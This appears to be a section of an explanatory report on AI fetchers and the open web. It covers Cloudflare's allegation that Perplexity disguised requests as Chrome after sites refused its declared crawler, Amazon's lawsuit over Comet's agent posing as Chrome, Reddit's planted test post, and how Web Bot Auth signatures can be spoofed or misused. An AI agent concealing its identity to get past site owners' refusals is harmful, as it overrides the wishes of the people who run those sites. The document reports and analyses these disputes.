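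The table gives the published policies for fetches that users request. Perplexity's entry comes from Botcrawl and dates from April 2026. The other entries come from the companies' own pages. OpenAI's and Google's date from May, and Anthropic's dates from November.

| Company | Name the fetcher gives | Published IP addresses | robots.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Yes | Generally ignores it |
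| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Yes | Rules "may not apply" |
| Google | Google-Agent | Yes | Generally ignores it |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Yes | Obeys it |

By 2026, Perplexity's position on robots.txt had become the usual one. That is weak evidence that the position is right, because all three companies that hold it benefit from reaching more pages. But it makes it hard to single out Perplexity for ignoring the file.

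All four published policies, including Perplexity's, call for fetchers to identify themselves, and none claims a right to pose as a browser. If Cloudflare's account of its test is correct, the disguised requests went against Perplexity's stated practice as well as the websites' wishes.

Kozak's suggestion of new rules has made some progress, though not on this question. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic began to recognise a signal, adapted from an IETF working group's draft, that site owners can use to state that nobody may train AI on their content. This lets owners object to training without shutting out readers' assistants, but the signal doesn't cover whether an assistant may fetch a page.

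For now, an owner who wants to keep out all four fetchers needs a firewall rule for each one except Anthropic's. Anthropic asks owners to use robots.txt instead and warns that blocking its IP addresses may not work properly, because its software then can't read the file.

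## Court cases over undeclared access by Perplexity

No court appears to have ruled on Cloudflare's accusation, and neither company appears to have sued the other over it. In the closest case, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its AI browser, Comet, alleging that the browser's agent presented itself as Google Chrome. Amazon won an early order against Perplexity but lost it on appeal on 4 August 2026. The judges based their decision on whose computer contacted Amazon, and did not decide whether the agent had to identify itself by name.

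### Comet's user-agent string

Comet works much like Chrome but includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can carry out tasks on websites. Someone with an Amazon account can ask it to find and buy a pack of batteries.

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for instance through the user-agent string, and to stay in the public parts of the store, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon also tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, but neither worked.

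In its complaint, which Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon wrote that Perplexity "falsely identifies" the agent's activity as coming from Chrome, so that the agent "covertly poses as a human customer". Comet does send Chrome's user-agent string, as do some other browsers based on Chrome's code. Amazon wanted a signal that the user had switched the Assistant on, which a string naming Comet would not have provided, because people also shop by hand in Comet.

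The user-agent string matters more for Comet than for Perplexity-User. Perplexity-User's requests come from published IP addresses, but the Comet Assistant works through the customer's own computer, so its requests come from an ordinary home or office connection and can't be identified by IP address or ASN. If the string doesn't name the agent, Amazon has to guess from the visitor's behavior.

### The injunction of March 2026

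Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a defendant while the case continues. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on California's equivalent, the CDAFA. Both are criminal laws that also let victims sue.

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. She thought the question was close, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), but found that Amazon would probably win. In her view, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if Amazon's customers had given theirs.

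Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power Ventures gathered people's social media updates on one page with their consent, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though users had willingly shared their logins. Perplexity's position looked similar because it also had its customers' consent and had received a letter telling it to stop.

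McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, called Chesney's ruling a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents. That is harsh, but the judge's short written order paid little attention to who was accessing Amazon's computers, which became the central issue on appeal.

The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction later in March. Perplexity had argued that the only relevant access "was by users of the Comet browser, not by Perplexity", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

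### Why the appeals court ruled for Perplexity

To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, that it lacked authorization or exceeded it, and that it obtained information as a result. The computer must be "protected", which includes any computer used in interstate commerce, and the loss must total at least $5,000 within a year. The three appeal judges based their decision only on the first requirement, access.

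They began with what happens when a customer asks the Assistant to shop:

1. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser is showing and sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers.
2. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send back an instruction.
3. The browser on the customer's computer carries out the instruction and communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges then considered whether Perplexity itself was using the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court had held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that "access" means entering a computer system or a part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without permission, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person, which in law includes a company. They wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the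 user is the person who enters Amazon's computers with it. Perplexity did not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were illegally accessing Amazon, its users might be guilty of helping. The judges thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted that, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026).

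They treated *Power Ventures* as a case about authorization. The court in that case had assumed, with little analysis, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that the company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook without passing through a user's machine.

At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer made the good argument that the customer can't be the only one accessing Amazon, because the shopping stops if the link between Perplexity and the customer's computer breaks. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could put a smaller AI model inside the browser, which would then work without the link, and Amazon would be no happier. That is true, but where the browser runs is also an engineering choice, and the ruling depends heavily on the browser being on the customer's computer.

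The judges' reasoning is weakest on California's law, the CDAFA, which also covers "causing to be accessed" and defines access to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers select the next click, which sends input to Amazon. The judges accepted that the state definition was broader, but held that the question was still who accessed the computer or caused the access, and that this was the user. It is not obvious why the user and Perplexity could not both have caused it.

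On the other requirements for an injunction, the judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September 2026, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case has gone back to the district court, which appears to have made no major ruling since. The appeal judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, so Amazon can still try to prove its case.

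### What the appeals court left open

The judges limited their holding to "access" under the two hacking laws, as applied to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as interfering with someone's property. In a footnote, they said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor, quotes the footnote in comments that follow McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

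The ruling against Amazon does not stop a website from blocking an agent it can recognise. Wilson Sonsini also points to other federal laws that the judges did not consider, including the ban on circumvention in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar.

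The appeal judges did not say whether Perplexity should have given Comet's agent a distinct user-agent string. They had decided that Perplexity wasn't accessing Amazon's computers, so the string made no difference. Amazon had also accused Perplexity of computer fraud, "including by hiding its agentic activity", and concealment matters more to that claim. But the fraud claim was not before the judges, because Amazon based its request for an injunction on the simpler claim of unauthorized access. The fraud claim also requires access, so it would probably fail for the same reason.

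Amazon's terms are a more promising source of a duty to identify agents, but the duty may fall on the wrong people. *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that failing to identify an agent is a matter of contract. It adds that Amazon's rules on agents address the customers who use them, not companies like Perplexity. On that reading, a shopper breaks the rules when Comet's agent identifies itself as Chrome in its user-agent string, even though Perplexity chose that name and the shopper may not know the string exists.

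Goldman is uneasy about this and expects no easy answer. If websites can enforce such terms against users, people could face legal trouble for not checking whether a site allows their software. On the other hand, Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and website operators need some power to refuse visitors, if only to fend off attacks.

The ruling may also make agents harder to recognise. Wilson Sonsini's main advice to companies that run agents is to avoid connecting their own computers directly to other people's websites. A company that follows this advice will send its agents through its customers' computers, where websites have the most trouble telling them from people. Accurate user-agent strings matter most for these agents, but the ruling does not require them.

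### The briefs from civil liberties groups

Two groups of organisations supported Perplexity's appeal with amicus briefs, which are written arguments from non-parties to a case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed one with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and three other organisations. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its Northern California affiliate filed the other with the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University.

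The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) described Comet as a system in which only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon, an account the judges largely adopted. EFF later reported that the judges wrote in their opinion that its explanation described the system "most clearly".

EFF and Mozilla also argued that most of Amazon's pages are public. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had kept collecting public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that access "without authorization" doesn't apply to public websites. It compared a login to a gate and said a public page has none. The judges could decide Amazon's case without this argument, but it matters a good deal for Cloudflare's accusation.

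In the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the two organisations were more worried about journalists and researchers, who use similar software to study large platforms. They argued that a service "stands in the user's shoes" when it fetches, at the user's request, what the user is allowed to see. If a cease-and-desist letter could make such a fetch a crime, they argued, a company could send one to the people investigating it. They cited a survey of 167 researchers, which found that more than 100 studies of the social network X had stopped, stalled or changed direction. Over half of the people interviewed mentioned fear that X would sue.

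Neither brief argues that an agent may conceal what it is or answers Amazon's complaint about Chrome's name, but both describe some research that depends on concealment. EFF and Mozilla cite a 2016 investigation in which ProPublica used software to simulate an Amazon customer without a Prime membership and found that Amazon was hiding the best deals from many customers. The ACLU and Knight describe researchers who created fictitious profiles to test housing and job websites for discrimination.

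These tests might fail if the software identified itself, because the website could show it different results. That is a strong argument against requiring every automated visitor to identify itself, but a much weaker one for letting an answer engine go undeclared. Researchers conceal their software to learn how a website treats ordinary people. Perplexity wants the text of a page, and needs to conceal its crawler only if the site's owner has refused to supply that text.

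### Applying the ruling to Cloudflare's accusation

The requests that Cloudflare described differ from Comet's in nearly every respect that mattered to the appeal judges.

| | Comet's agent on Amazon | The undeclared requests in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer that contacts the website | The customer's own | A server run by or for Perplexity |
| Login | The customer's Amazon account | None |
| Pages | Public listings and private account pages | Public pages |
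| How the owner refused | Terms, a letter and technical blocks | robots.txt and firewall rules |
| Name given | Chrome | Chrome, after a refused request as Perplexity-User |

The main reason for the ruling does not apply to the crawling Cloudflare alleged. When Cloudflare's engineers asked Perplexity about the test sites, the engineers' computers contacted only Perplexity, and other servers fetched the pages. The law firms Ropes & Gray and Cooley warn that a company whose servers contact a website directly might count as accessing it.

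The judges' point about tools does apply here, but it works against Perplexity. If software cannot access anything on its own, some person or company must be using it. The engineers asked a question, but Perplexity chose the software, ran it or hired somebody to run it, and decided how the software would respond to a refusal. Renting a Browserbase browser would probably not change this, since the browser is also a tool. Only a very generous reading of the ruling would treat Perplexity's customer as the one who entered the website.

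Goldman mentions an older case that looks closer to Cloudflare's accusation. In 2007 Ticketmaster sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. The facts remain murky, but as Goldman understands them, the brokers ran the software and RMG relayed their purchases through many IP addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories, even though RMG's customers gave the orders there too.

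Even if Perplexity accessed the test sites, it probably did not break the CFAA, because the pages were public. Amazon accepted that the law does not apply to public websites, according to the ACLU and Knight. A website owner could argue that a firewall rule is a gate, and that Perplexity got around it by identifying itself as Chrome. This argument is stronger than one based on robots.txt or a letter, because a firewall does refuse requests. But the gate in *hiQ* is something like a password that every visitor needs, and a rule against Perplexity-User leaves the page open to almost anyone with a browser.

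Most website owners would also struggle to show a $5,000 loss. Even by Cloudflare's count, the undeclared requests averaged at most a few hundred a day per website, and serving that many costs very little.

Perplexity would probably escape liability under the CFAA in both disputes, on Amazon because the user did the accessing, and on the sites in Cloudflare's test because anybody could read the pages. Neither reason gives it a right to use a false name. The outcome under California's law is harder to predict, because that law's definition of access includes simply communicating with a computer, which Perplexity's servers would have done, and because *hiQ*'s reasoning about gates concerned the wording of the federal law.

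A site owner might do better with a contract claim. According to Ropes & Gray, after hiQ's victory on the CFAA, a district court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Judge Trina Thompson found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement, citing an alleged 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots. Her ruling concerned which court should hear Reddit's claims, so it did not settle whether Anthropic had broken the agreement.

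A publisher's terms could require automated visitors to identify themselves, as Amazon's did. But if anyone can read the site without an account, the publisher would first have to show that Perplexity had agreed to those terms.

### Reddit's planted post

Reddit sued Perplexity and several web-scraping companies in federal court in Manhattan in October 2025. One of those companies, SerpApi, sells the contents of search engines' result pages in a form that other software can use. Reddit claims that Perplexity got Reddit posts this way, from Google's results rather than from Reddit itself.

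Reddit said in its complaint that it had created a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach and that appeared nowhere else online. Within hours, it said, Perplexity's answer engine could reproduce the post's contents. Reddit concluded that Perplexity or one of the scraping companies must have taken the text from Google's results.

Reddit's test resembles Cloudflare's, because both companies planted text where nobody should have found it and then asked Perplexity about it. Cloudflare saw requests arrive at its own websites labelled as coming from Chrome. But if Reddit's post worked as described, its text reached Perplexity through Google, and Perplexity did not need to visit Reddit. A firewall rule on Reddit's servers could not have stopped that.

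The test is good evidence that the text reached Perplexity through Google, though it comes from a party to a lawsuit and involved a single post. It does not show which company collected the text. Seiden and colleagues, who had no stake in the litigation, also found text in Perplexity's answers that they traced to Google's crawler, which makes Reddit's account more believable.

Disguise is more central to this case than to Amazon's appeal. Educated Guesswork quotes an allegation that SerpApi advised its customers to send "fake" user-agent strings and change IP addresses, the same two methods that Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity. Reddit argues that this scraping violated the DMCA, which prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Under such a law, a false user-agent string could matter because it helped a scraper get past a barrier, even if ordinary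 readers could open the page behind it.

Masnick, who writes for Techdirt, thinks the theory is a stretch and raises two serious objections. Reddit's users, not Reddit, hold the copyright in their posts, and SerpApi was scraping Google, so the barrier at issue belongs to Google. Masnick reported in July 2026 that a judge had already dismissed a similar DMCA suit by Google against SerpApi, though Google may refile it.

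Reddit did better when a Manhattan judge largely declined to dismiss its case on 31 July 2026, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. At that stage a judge considers only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so the court has not yet ruled on the planted post. By September Reddit was also facing antitrust counterclaims over its $60 million deal with Google. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) reports an allegation that Bing, DuckDuckGo and two other search engines lost access to Reddit on 1 July 2024.

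The suit was still ongoing in November 2026, when Perplexity gave up trying to hire the law firm Proskauer Rose. Reddit had objected because it was a former client of the firm, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*. If the case reaches discovery, the two sides will have to exchange internal records, and Perplexity may have to explain what it bought from its suppliers and what it knew about how they got it.

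## Signed requests and Cloudflare's rules for declaring identity

The lawsuits may eventually show who collected which pages for Perplexity, but website operators have to decide whether to allow each request as it arrives. They can't rely on user-agent strings, which are easy to fake, or on published IP addresses, which don't cover rented browsers.

Operators of honest agents may also have reason to identify them as Chrome. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that the operator of an agent built on Chrome's code may want it to name Chrome so that pages display properly, yet still want websites to tell it apart from other visitors. In May 2025, less than three months before it accused Perplexity, Cloudflare wrote that agents often send Chrome's user-agent string because they have no clear way to identify themselves as partly automated browsers.

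Cloudflare's proposed remedy was Web Bot Auth, under which an automated visitor adds a cryptographic signature to its requests.

### How a website checks a signature

The operator first generates a pair of linked keys, which are long numbers. Its software uses the private key, which the operator keeps secret, to compute a signature from a piece of text. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the text, but not to create a signature. The check fails if even one character of the text changes.

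Google is trying this out with Google-Agent, the fetcher behind its browsing agents, under the identity agent.bot.goog, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent*. Suppose somebody asks one of these agents to compare kettles, and it needs a page from shop.example. Under Meunier and Major's draft, the exchange would go like this:

1. Google has already put its public key in a file at a fixed location on agent.bot.goog.
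2. Google's software writes the request for the kettle page and adds three header lines. Signature-Agent tells the shop to look for the key at agent.bot.goog. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, along with an expiry time. Signature contains the signature itself.
3. The shop's server downloads the key file from agent.bot.goog, unless it has a recent copy.
4. It finds the right key in the file, checks that the signature hasn't expired, and checks that it matches the listed parts of the request.
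5. If everything fits, the server records the visitor as agent.bot.goog and applies whatever rule the shop's owner has set for that visitor.

The Signature-Input line would look roughly like this:

```
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1780000000;expires=1780000060;
    keyid="...";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

Here "@authority" stands for the domain the agent is visiting, shop.example. The server uses the "keyid", a short code computed from the public key, to identify which key to use. The two long numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970, so this signature lasts for one minute. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, but Cloudflare suggests about a minute, as Rijo notes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026).

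A scraper that writes "Google-Agent" in its user-agent string still can't produce Google's signature. If it names agent.bot.goog but signs with its own key, the shop won't find that key in Google's file.

This trick could still fool a shop whose server saved the scraper's key during an earlier visit, when the scraper gave its own domain. If the server looks up keys without checking which domain each one came from, the signature passes and the shop credits the visit to Google. Google would never find out, because nobody fetched its file. Meunier and Major therefore require websites to look up each key together with the address that published it.

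A copied signature has limited use. If it covers only the domain shop.example, it works for any page on that site until it expires, but not on any other site. An agent can also sign the path of the page, or include a random number that the website refuses to accept twice. Cloudflare doesn't check for such repeats, according to Rijo, so it wants signatures to expire quickly.

The theft of a private key would be more serious, because Google could only remove the matching public key from its file, and websites with a saved copy would keep accepting the thief's requests until they refreshed it. Search Engine Journal's claim that nobody can spoof Web Bot Auth is therefore a little too strong, though a signature is far harder to fake than a name.

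Checking signatures adds little overhead. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, measured about 0.2 milliseconds of extra time per request on a single processor core, and the headers added 392 bytes.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature from agent.bot.goog proves that the sender held a key published at that address. The shop has to learn from another source that the address belongs to Google. Even a valid signature from an unfamiliar domain may not help the shop much, because it doesn't show who runs the agent or whether the agent is harmless. An operator that has ruined one domain's reputation can also start again with another.

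The signature doesn't show why Google wanted the page either. An agent can sign a statement of its purpose, but Chowdhury points out that this proves only who made the statement, not that it is true. The shop also can't tell whether a person really asked about kettles, because Meunier and Major's protocol doesn't cover user authentication. Once the shop has sent the page, the signature doesn't affect whether Google stores, summarises or trains a model on it.

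Web Bot Auth can't settle the argument about user-requested fetches, because a website has to take Perplexity's word that a person asked for the page, whether or not the request is signed.

Signing is voluntary, which is its biggest limitation. If Perplexity-User had signed its requests to Cloudflare's test sites, the firewall would have identified it with more certainty and still refused it. The Chrome requests that followed would have had no signature, like the requests of nearly every human reader. Meunier and Major write that website operators can infer nothing from a missing signature, not even that the visitor is automated. They designed the protocol for honest software whose operators want websites to recognise it.

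Signatures could have been more useful in the argument over who sent the 3 to 6 million undeclared requests a day. If Browserbase had signed every request its browsers sent, Cloudflare could have separated that traffic from everybody else's. But a signature in Browserbase's name alone would not have identified which customer was using the browser.

There are several ways to add that information. Amazon's hosted browser for AI agents signs with one key for the whole service, but Rijo reports that Amazon plans separate keys for its customers. Meunier and Major also allow more than one signature on a request, so a rental company and its customer could both sign. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* proposes a simpler method, a header line in which the intermediary names the company it is working for, such as "openai". Any of these methods would have let Cloudflare count Perplexity's share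 of Browserbase's traffic if Perplexity and Browserbase had both wanted that.

### Who signs requests today

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The IETF chartered a working group for it in October 2025, and the group approved its first version of the draft on 1 September 2026, according to the document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). This approval means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change.

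Companies are adopting the protocol without waiting for the IETF. When Corral and colleagues accused Perplexity in August 2025, they mentioned that ChatGPT's agent was already signing its requests. That agent is separate from ChatGPT-User, the fetcher in Cloudflare's test. Rijo writes that the web-hosting company Vercel, the shopping platform Shopify and the login company Stytch support the protocol, and that Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare to build payment schemes for AI agents based on it.

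Google is more cautious. Google's *Changelog* describes an "experimental phase" in May 2026, when some of its user agents were starting to sign requests. Rijo reports that Google signs only some requests and advises websites to keep IP addresses and reverse DNS as their main checks. The shop in the example therefore shouldn't treat a request with the Google-Agent name as fake just because it is unsigned.

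Browserbase very probably signs at least some of its requests too, though it isn't clear what share. It described signing as something it "will be able" to do, but it is one of Cloudflare's signed agents, which Lee defined as agents whose browsing platform signs their requests, with Cloudflare validating the signatures.

### Cloudflare's five principles

In the post accusing Perplexity, Corral and colleagues also set out how a well-meaning bot should behave:

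- It identifies itself honestly, with a unique user-agent string and either a list of IP addresses or Web Bot Auth, and gives contact details.
- It doesn't flood websites with requests, scrape sensitive data or use stealth to avoid detection.
- It has a clear purpose that website owners can easily look up.
- It does only one kind of job, so that an owner can admit a company's search crawler and refuse its training crawler.
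- It follows robots.txt and rate limits, and never gets around security measures.

Cloudflare presented these principles as preferences that the internet had already made clear. That is roughly right about honest identification, which all the big AI companies with published policies at least say they practice. It is less convincing about robots.txt, because OpenAI, which Cloudflare cited as a good example, changed its policy for ChatGPT-User four months later and would no longer meet that requirement. Googlebot doesn't meet the requirement for separate bots, because Google uses it for both search and AI.

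Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots for allegedly breaking these rules. Lee and Becker explain that until July 2026, Cloudflare's basic bot protection and its rule templates for large customers let verified bots through by default. After the removal, a website with those settings would have treated Perplexity-User like any other unlisted bot. A website with no bot protection would have kept serving it.

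In a sense, though, removing Perplexity's verified status penalized the wrong requests. That status helps only a bot that identifies itself, so removing it didn't affect the requests that used Chrome's name, which Cloudflare handled with a separate firewall rule. Perplexity lost easy access for its 20 to 25 million declared requests a day, including those to websites whose owners didn't object to them. Cloudflare could reasonably answer that a penalty has to take away something the company values.

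### Whether Perplexity is verified again

There are some signs that Cloudflare restored Perplexity, though it doesn't seem to have announced doing so. In June 2026, Cloudflare's public bot directory had an entry for Perplexity-User that gave its category, its documentation and an address for a Web Bot Auth key on a Perplexity domain. So Perplexity had evidently prepared to sign this fetcher's requests, though a published key doesn't show how many it signs.

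Lee and Elmore wrote in August 2026 that the earlier directory had "only included known good bots". If that is accurate, Cloudflare regarded Perplexity-User as a good bot again by June. In July Cloudflare introduced BotBase, a database that also tracks bots that misbehave, so a listing after that date would be weaker evidence of Cloudflare's approval.

None of this is confirmation. Some directory entries have an explicit label, such as the July 2026 entry in which Cloudflare marks one of its own bots "Verified", and a category and a key address are not equivalent to that label. The directory may also have kept entries for bots that had lost their status, regardless of what Lee and Elmore remembered.

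Cloudflare's current rules make the answer harder to guess. They require verified bots to obey robots.txt, which Perplexity-User generally doesn't do. In October 2026, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced continuous checks on whether verified bots respect robots.txt and slow down when a website tells them they are sending too many requests. A strict reading would exclude Perplexity-User, but also Google-Agent for the same reason. Cloudflare may well judge fetchers that act for users more leniently.

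### The settings of 2026

On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare replaced its single switch for blocking AI bots with three settings. Search covers bots that build an index to answer later questions, Agent covers software that acts for a person in real time, and Training covers crawlers that collect text for AI models. Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) explains that site owners can allow each group, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with ads. Perplexity-User would presumably count as an agent, since Lee and Becker give ChatGPT-User as an example.

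Cloudflare also announced stricter defaults for websites that joined from 15 September. Lee and Becker reasoned that an advertisement shows the owner wants a person to see the page. Lee's *Say it once* described a milder version in August, before those defaults took effect.

| Setting | Plan of July for new websites | Revision of August |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Allow | Allow |
| Agent | Block on pages with ads | No block in general; not stated for sites that earn money from ads |
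| Training | Block on pages with ads | Disallow if the owner says the site earns money from ads; otherwise allow |

The revision matters for Perplexity because the July plan would have blocked user-requested fetches on many news sites by default. Lee wrote that websites outside the publishing group would start with no blocks. For publishers, Lee mentioned only a default against training, so it is unclear whether the block on agents remains.

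#### Crawlers with more than one purpose

The July plan would also apply the strictest matching rule to crawlers that collect pages for both search and training. A website that blocked training would therefore also block Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's BingBot. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* observed that this rewarded companies like OpenAI, which separate their crawlers, and punished the three that didn't.

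By August Cloudflare had offered such crawlers a way out. Under Lee's conditions, a crawler can keep its access to a website that disallows training if its operator does four things:

- It respects a "no training" preference in robots.txt.
- It lets owners opt out of AI summaries.
- It shows owners which of their pages it made available for training and how those pages did in search.
- It can show publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a website's ordinary search results.

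On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced an "Accountable" designation as part of what it called a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. The designation lets site owners stay visible in search while disallowing AI training.

These promises are useful to website owners, and were probably more useful than a block that few owners could have used without losing too much traffic. Chowdhury writes that Google supplies roughly 88% of referral traffic. But Cloudflare relaxed its principle of one bot per job for companies that websites depend on. Perplexity has much less bargaining power. Chowdhury cites Cloudflare figures for mid-2026 showing that Perplexity's crawlers requested nearly 190 pages for every visitor Perplexity sent back, compared with about five for Google.

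### Whether honesty pays

Lee and Becker want a web in which being honest "earns you more access, not less". Cloudflare gives honest agents some advantages. A verified bot can access any site whose owner allows its category, while Cloudflare's bot protection blocks unverified bots by default. Lee and Elmore add that a bot declaring itself should face fewer obstacles on websites that want it.

Declaring its identity puts a bot at a disadvantage on websites that don't want it, because the owner can easily block it by name. If the same software poses as Chrome, Cloudflare has to detect that it isn't a person before blocking it.

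Cloudflare is still trying to improve its detection. Its tool Precursor monitors a visitor's behavior throughout a session instead of checking it once at the start, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*. This should work best on agents that click through several pages, since a fetcher that loads one article and leaves provides much less behavior to analyze.

The behaviour that Cloudflare alleged is also harder to discourage than a permanent disguise. Software that identifies itself first, and poses as Chrome only after a site refuses it, gets every benefit offered to declared bots as well as some of the pages it was refused. Treating declared bots better therefore doesn't remove the incentive to use a disguise after a refusal.

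The risk of a penalty could remove the incentive to disguise a crawler. Suppose an assistant wants pages from 100 websites, 20 of which use Cloudflare, and a fifth of the websites in each group refuse it by name. If it accepts the refusals, it can read 80 websites. If it tries again while posing as Chrome and succeeds half the time, it can read 90. If Cloudflare then catches it and all 20 of Cloudflare's websites block it, it can read only 72. With these invented numbers, the disguise lets the assistant read more websites on average unless the chance of getting caught is above about 56%.

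The real figures will differ, and a company also has to consider lawsuits and its reputation. Half is only slightly more than the share of refused pages on which Zhang's automated browser got a successful response. The penalty in the example is probably too harsh, since not every owner follows Cloudflare's defaults. Still, the threat of removal would be enough of a deterrent by itself only if Cloudflare caught disguised retries fairly reliably. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across more than 20% of web domains "a deterrent with teeth", but it deters only a company that expects to be caught.

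Another approach is to give owners fewer reasons to refuse honest agents. An owner who likes Claude-User because it obeys robots.txt, but distrusts Perplexity-User, can't treat them differently with a single setting for all agents. Under such a setting, a well-behaved agent gets no more access than its worst-behaved competitor. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, criticises Cloudflare because its new feature writes robots.txt files from three settings that can't express a policy for each crawler. Owners can turn the feature off and write their own rules, as Lee notes, but many will not bother.

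### One company at the gate

Perplexity had an obvious interest in warning of a "two-tiered internet", but people with no stake in the dispute also worry that one company could decide which agents may read the web.

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accepts signatures as a sound building block but objects to the programme Cloudflare has built on them. To become a verified bot or signed agent, an operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic. If the traffic drops off, Cloudflare removes the bot from its list until the traffic returns. The post grants that these requirements are quality control for Cloudflare's customers but calls them gatekeeping for the wider web. A student who builds a good reading assistant for 30 people would have trouble qualifying.

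Chowdhury is more troubled by the defaults. Cloudflare sits in front of a fifth of the web, so its preselected settings become the starting point for many new websites, and most people leave defaults alone. The criticism was of the July plan, which Cloudflare had already softened, but the speed of the change rather supports the point. Within about seven weeks, Cloudflare announced a block on every AI assistant for the ad-funded pages of new customers and then at least partly withdrew it. Chowdhury also notes that Cloudflare both publishes the statistics on how much AI companies take from websites and sells the remedy.

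One good reply is that the website's owner, not Cloudflare, has the final say on all three settings. The signature protocol is also public, one of its two authors works for Google, and a website can check signatures on its own server without consulting Cloudflare. Someone also has to sort honest bots from dishonest ones, and small websites can't investigate thousands of operators themselves.

The reply about the open protocol is weaker than it looks, though. A signature identifies the visiting domain, but the owner of a small website still won't know whether to trust an unfamiliar one. Meunier and Major deliberately don't define a way for website owners to share their opinions of an agent with each other. Most owners will therefore get those opinions from a company that keeps a list, and Cloudflare has one of the biggest. The danger would be much smaller if there were several competing lists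 and owners could switch between them as easily as between ad blockers' filter lists.

Some people, such as the researchers in the ACLU's brief who test websites for discrimination, also have good reasons not to identify their software at all. Meunier and Major forbid keys tied to a particular person, but a researcher who works alone and signs with a key on a personal website is still easy to identify. Lee and Becker concede that their system may not extend beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable", and suggest exploring ways to limit each visitor's requests while preserving privacy. In November 2026, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* proposed a collaborative approach to the related problem that websites see only the intermediary and not the user behind it.

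### terms.txt

Chowdhury proposes a rival design that a website can enforce on its own server. The owner publishes a file named terms.txt, which resembles robots.txt but sets terms for each part of the site and each purpose. A newspaper might let search crawlers and assistants read its ordinary articles, charge AI companies $0.002 for each page they take for training, and charge assistants a cent for a premium article.

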